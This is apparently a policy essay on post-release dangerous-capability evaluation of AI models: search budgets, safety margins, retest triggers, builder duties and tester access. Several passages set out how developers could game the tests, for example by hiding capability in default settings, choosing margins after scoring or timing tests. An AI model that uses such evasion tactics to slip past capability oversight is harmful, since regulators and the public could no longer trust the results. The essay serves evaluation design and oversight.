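| Budget of $100,000 | 61% | Yes | $10 million |
| Margin, at $1,000 | 47% + 10 points = 57% | Yes | $100,000 |
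| Retest, at $1,000 | 47% now, 50% in three months | Yes, after three months | $100,000 per test |
| Builder | 61%, in the builder's system | Only the builder has to act | The builder pays |

The fees assume $1 per attempt in standard settings and $10 in the scaffold. They leave out the cost of building the evaluator.

The two budgets give opposite answers, but the actual crossing may be much closer to the smaller one. If each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, as in AISI's cyber tests, the score at a budget of $B$ per task is

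$$\text{score}(B) \approx 47 + 7\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{B}{\$1{,}000}\right)$$

and the model reaches 50% at about $2,700 per task. One point a month then has the same effect as a budget that grows by 39% a month. If outsiders kept up that pace for 14 months, $1,000 would buy the 61% that cost $100,000 at release.

### Standard settings and the best scaffold

Testing in standard settings is cheap and easy for other teams to repeat. It fairly shows what an ordinary customer could do with little effort, but it misses most of what an attacker could add. The model in the example scores 30 points below the threshold in standard settings, yet spending $2,700 per task would probably raise its score above the threshold. False alarms are rarer than misses like this one and come mostly from leaked answers.

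The developer also decides which settings are standard. It could limit the model's reasoning and switch off useful tools by default, then sell fuller reasoning and the tools as extras. The effect of two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score suggests that such choices could easily hide the fact that a model has crossed the threshold.

A test with the best scaffold costs little more and catches faults of this kind. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that a model's success rises steeply once it has a few basic parts, such as a command line and a tool for reading and writing files, and then levels off. The study did not test this hypothesis, but the hypothesis fits the small differences Liu and Han found between coding agents. A tester therefore probably gains little by looking for the best possible scaffold. But a single attempt still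 leaves out the nine points that $1,000 of search adds in the example.

The result can also go out of date the next day. It can be too high if the scaffold's author tuned it on the same public tasks, since no attacker would match that score on new ones. A developer could game the rule by testing only the scaffolds it already knows, or by finishing its tests just before a better one comes out. This would be harder if outside testers could nominate a scaffold that the developer had to run.

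### Choosing the actor and the budget

With a budget test, showing that a model is below the threshold usually costs more than showing that it has crossed. To show a crossing, the tester can raise spending on all the unsolved tasks together and stop at the 50th success. On the assumed curve, that happens at $2,700 per task, for a total of less than $190,000. If the model levelled off at 49% instead, the tester would have to spend $100,000 on each of the 51 remaining tasks, or $5.1 million, to rule out a crossing at that budget. A developer can save most of this by extrapolating from a smaller test, but it needs to add a margin for the uncertainty.

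The budget should be based on the threat. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's report on practices among the large AI developers, describes testers matching their effort to what relevant attackers would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. The alternatives limit the budget. If a criminal group could hire someone to complete a task for $5,000, it would have no reason to spend $100,000 on a search for the same result. At $5,000, the model in the example scores about 52%, so it crosses the threshold even with this limit. The limit doesn't apply to tasks that no available expert would agree to do.

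Potential profits matter too, because even a very large search could pay for itself. Wei and colleagues cite estimates that ransomware alone brings attackers more than a billion dollars a year.

The number of actors is easier to overlook. Suppose a search that costs $1,000 has a 0.1% chance of producing a particular catastrophic attack. A test that gives one person $1,000 would almost certainly find nothing. But if 1,000 people each ran the search independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. For harms that need only one success, the developer should therefore set the budget according to what all likely attackers could spend in total.

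A tester with the right budget may still spend it badly. In the example, the tester reported 47%, but an attacker whose search was 20 times cheaper would get about 56% for $1,000. TurboEvolve was cheaper than OpenEvolve by that factor on the circle puzzle. The Frontier Model Forum report adds that attackers could combine models with complementary strengths, which a test of one model would miss. False alarms are likely when the tester's staff are much more skilled than the actor they stand in for, or have an evaluator that the actor could not get.

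A developer could game the budget rule by basing it on an actor with little money and skill. It could also raise its prices. Doubling the price of every call lowers the score by about two points at any given budget, so a model that scored 51% at $1,000 would drop to 49% without becoming any safer. Stating the budget in tokens as well as dollars would expose the effect of the price increase.

### How large a margin

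A margin adds nothing to the cost of the test and catches the model in the example before release. But it causes more false alarms, because the developer will also restrict some models that would never have crossed the threshold.

A reasonable margin covers the growth expected before the developer can act, plus the error in the measurement:

$$M = g\,(T+R) + zs$$

Here $g$ is the monthly gain, $T$ the months until the next test, $R$ the months needed to put safeguards in place, $s$ the typical error in the score, and $z$ a multiplier set by the developer's chosen confidence level. With a gain of one point a month, six months between tests, one month to add safeguards, an error of two points and 90% confidence ($z = 1.28$), the margin is 9.6 points, close to the ten in the example.

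The EU Code requires a margin of this sort but does not give a number. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists factors to take into account, including later improvements in capability, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Companies have also been vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google 25% for how it allows for later enhancements, partly because Google had not explained the methods or forecasts behind its "safety buffer". Past accuracy is probably the best place to start. A developer can look up what outsiders have achieved with its last few models since release and compare this with its own test scores.

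The developer could also test with a larger budget instead of adding a margin to the score. On the assumed curve, a 27-fold increase in spending raises the score by ten points, so testing at $27,000 per task would replace adding ten points at $1,000. This costs more, but it measures part of the gain instead of assuming it. If extra search doesn't help on a set of tasks, the score stays flat and the model passes, whereas a fixed margin would add ten points regardless. The larger budget would not account for a new kind of search that works better at every budget.

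The easiest way to cheat is to choose the margin after seeing the score. A developer whose model scored 47% could decide that a two-point margin was enough. Developers can avoid suspicion of this by registering the budget, margin and search method before the test. The Frontier Model Forum report notes that preregistration is sometimes undesirable because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. Publishing any later changes, with reasons, would mostly solve that problem.

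### When to test again

Retesting a frozen model is informative only if something else has changed. If the search program and prices are the same as last year, the score will be too, apart from chance. The tester therefore has to look for better programs before each retest, and a developer could easily evade the rule by not looking for them.

The date of the next test should depend on how close the model is to the threshold. If a model scores 47%, gains one point a month, and the developer needs one month to act, the developer should retest within two months. With a fixed six-month interval, the developer would discover the crossing three months late, when the score was 53%. By the same reasoning, the developer could wait 14 months to retest a model at 35%, but that would be risky, because the scores of released models have often jumped within days when someone connected an existing search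 to them. The Frontier Model Forum report suggests treating results as valid for a limited time. That limit could be six months at most, and shorter for models near the threshold.

Technical triggers can catch the jumps. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they can define by time, user access, inference compute or affordances, among other things. For a frozen model, useful triggers would include:

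- the price of running it halves, which is worth about two points in the example;
- somebody reports a much better score with it than the developer found at the same cost;
- a new public search program does similar tasks far more cheaply;
- the developer raises usage limits or adds a powerful tool.

Someone also has to watch for these events. Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring agent leaderboards, code repositories and social media, and sharing intelligence about attackers with other organisations. A developer could weaken the triggers by limiting them to its own product changes, or by not assigning anyone to watch for them.

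Each retest costs up to $100,000 in the example. The tester could save $47,000 by skipping the tasks the model has already completed, but after the first test and three retests, the program would have spent $4,000 on each remaining task. That alone could raise the total to about 51%, and the tester would wrongly report a crossing at $1,000 per task. Rerunning all the tasks, or a random sample of them, avoids this error.

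### A duty on whoever builds the stronger system

The builder rule puts the duty on the person whose system scored 61% using the developer's model, not on the developer. Suppose the duty begins when a system is over the threshold and at least 20 points above the developer's best published score. The 61% system is 23 points above the best scaffold, so its builder would have to assess it and add safeguards.

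Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, treat anyone who modifies another company's model as a downstream developer, including someone who only builds a scaffold around it. They consider requiring downstream developers to test for new dangerous capabilities and to report risks and incidents. These duties would be a small burden for the model's developer but could be a heavy one for a small company, especially one that lacks the access or information to test the model properly. Goemans and colleagues think model developers could help by publishing detailed model cards that explain the purpose and limits of their tests.

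The rule would miss criminals and anyone who keeps a system private. It might also catch a security company whose customers are all defenders. Builders could avoid it by working in stages. If three companies in turn raised the score from 38% to 46%, 54% and 61%, the total gain would be 23 points but no company would have added 20, so lawmakers would have to measure the gain from the original model. A developer could also use the rule to avoid its own duties, for instance by letting a closely linked company build the strongest system.

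Williams and colleagues expect regulators will need to make model developers reduce the risks from later modifications. They would add duties for builders only where builders could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They also warn that rules for model developers could lead them to restrict useful modifications too much.

### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows how the answers change if the developer releases the weights, if the search relies on a poor evaluator, or if people already have a free model that is almost as good.

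| Rule | Open weights | Poor evaluator | Older free model at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | No | No | No |
| Best scaffold | No | No | No |
| Budget of $1,000 | No | No (39%) | No |
| Budget of $100,000 | Yes | No (43%) | Yes |
| Ten-point margin | Yes | No (49%) | Yes |
| Retest | Yes after three months, too late to recall the model | Yes after 11 months at the same pace | Yes after three months |
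| Builder | A duty only on builders the authorities can find | No duty | A duty, but the builder could switch models |

Releasing the weights makes the retest rule nearly useless by itself, because the developer can't withdraw the model when its score reaches 50%. Scores on release day don't change, but the margin has to cover the whole period in which people might use the weights. If scores rise one point a month for two years, and the allowance for error stays the same, the margin would be about 27 points, and any model above 23% at $1,000 would count as over the threshold. A test of search alone would also miss gains from fine-tuning. For example, Wei and colleagues' hacking model did better on new tasks after it was trained on just 33 of its own successful attempts.

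In the second variation, the search program uses a flawed simulator. The developer rechecks every success on a more reliable system and finds that only 39 of the 47 successes at $1,000 are real, and 43 of the 61 at $100,000. Spending a hundred times as much adds only four real successes, because most of the new ones exploit the simulator's flaws. Without the recheck, the developer would have raised a false alarm under four of the rules. Conversely, if attackers have a good evaluator and the tester doesn't, the tester may report 39% when attackers can reach 47%.

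In the third variation, an older free model scores 45% with the same $1,000, so the new release adds two points. None of the rules subtracts the older score, so the answers stay the same. But the older model limits what safeguards on the new one can achieve. If better search programs improve both models at the same pace, the older one reaches 50% after five months, whatever the developer does. Holding back the new model would delay reaching 50% with $1,000 by two months, which could justify temporary restrictions but hardly permanent ones.

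The EU Code makes a similar comparison to decide whether a company must protect a model's weights against theft. A company is exempt if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download. The new model in the example is slightly more capable, so the exemption would not apply. But a developer might be able to claim it by comparing the two models in standard settings, if the older one happened to do better there.

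### Reporting a curve

A curve of score against cost is more useful than "47%" alone because it shows how close the threshold is, what it would cost to reach it, and whether more spending still helps. Wei and colleagues plotted such curves for several ways of improving their hacking agent, so a reader can find the best method for any budget they tested.

Companies currently report much less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies disclose. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists two uses of extra compute that Anthropic reported: flexible token limits in cyber tests, and results for five tries in some tests on biological and similar weapons. The five-try results give one point near the low-compute end of the curve.

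Cost needs to be measured as carefully as the score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, sets a spending limit for each run and counts a run that exceeds it as a failure. It adds the price of paid tools, such as web searches and records of who had owned an internet domain, to the model fees. It counts the full price even when the software reused a stored record, because a new user would have to pay it. The paper discloses that its totals exclude servers, storage and the time staff spent reviewing results, so readers can add those costs.

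Wei and colleagues also separate the computing an attacker uses to prepare an agent from the computing used in each attack, since the same preparation can serve many attacks. If finding a better workflow costs $20,000 and each attack then costs $50, the average cost is $20,050 for one target but only $70 each for 1,000 targets. A curve that combined the two costs for a single target would greatly overstate the cost per target of attacking many.

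Alongside the curve, an evaluator should report:

- how many searches they ran per task, and how much the results varied;
- tokens and hours used, since prices change;
- how much expert work went into the prompts, the evaluator and the search program;
- how many successes passed a separate check;
- whether the score was still rising at the largest budget;
- the same curve for the best older free model.

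Testers can publish the curve and show the search program and its scoring code only to vetted reviewers or a regulator.

### What outside testers need

Most outside search only sends text to a model and reads its replies, so an outside tester can measure much of the gain without access to the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can query the model, including a version without safety training, and switch off the filters on its inputs and outputs. The middle level adds fine-tuning and the probabilities the model assigns to each token, and the highest adds full access to the model's internal workings.

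Testers need the version without safety training for a search test, because a refusal can look like a lack of ability. Token probabilities would also help, since they can give a more precise estimate from fewer samples. Full internal access matters less, except for models whose weights attackers might obtain. Charnock and colleagues include the design of the developer's own scaffold only at the highest access level, but testers who want to know what a search can add would benefit from it at much lower levels.

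Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that testers with three weeks or less usually can't build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests. A search with successive rounds takes even longer. If each round took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy, ten successive rounds would take more than six days. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

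Testers also need enough requests per minute to run many attempts at once. At $1,000 per task, the 100-task test could cost a small nonprofit $100,000 in fees. Under the Code, companies give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. Companies normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

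More access carries risks. A tester could leak trade secrets or misuse a model without safeguards, and the developer's staff have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think that temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and tests through a controlled interface can probably keep these risks manageable. They also want testers to keep access to a model after the developer has replaced it. Retests depend on this, because a tester can't measure a model's post-release gain using different weights.

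### Responses after release

If a retest shows that a hosted model has crossed the threshold, its developer can limit each customer's use, offer the riskiest abilities only to people whose identity it has checked, or withdraw the model. The EU Code lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the possible measures, along with releasing a model in stages from the start. The European Commission has been able to request information, model access or a recall since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

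Blocking only the dangerous searches is harder. A large legitimate search such as Klarna's might look much like an attacker's if the provider considers only the volume of requests. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a provider inspect a customer's logs only when a sudden rise in computing coincides with signs of dangerous content. This might work for models that a company hosts, but a cloud provider that only rents out chips usually can't see what its customers run on them. Checks on customers' identities may also conflict with privacy rules.

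The Frontier Model Forum report notes that being able to change or withdraw a model helps mainly with risks that grow gradually. If the first sign that a model has crossed the threshold is a catastrophic attack, it is too late to withdraw it. The developer in the example should therefore have its safeguards ready before the two-month retest, when it expects a score of 49%.

For open weights, most of the remaining options are outside the developer's control. Cloud companies can watch for misuse on their own machines, and governments can invest in the kinds of resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The developer can still help by running the search itself before release and privately reporting the flaws it finds. In the example, the software's maintainers would have about three months to fix these flaws before a $1,000 search could complete half the tasks.
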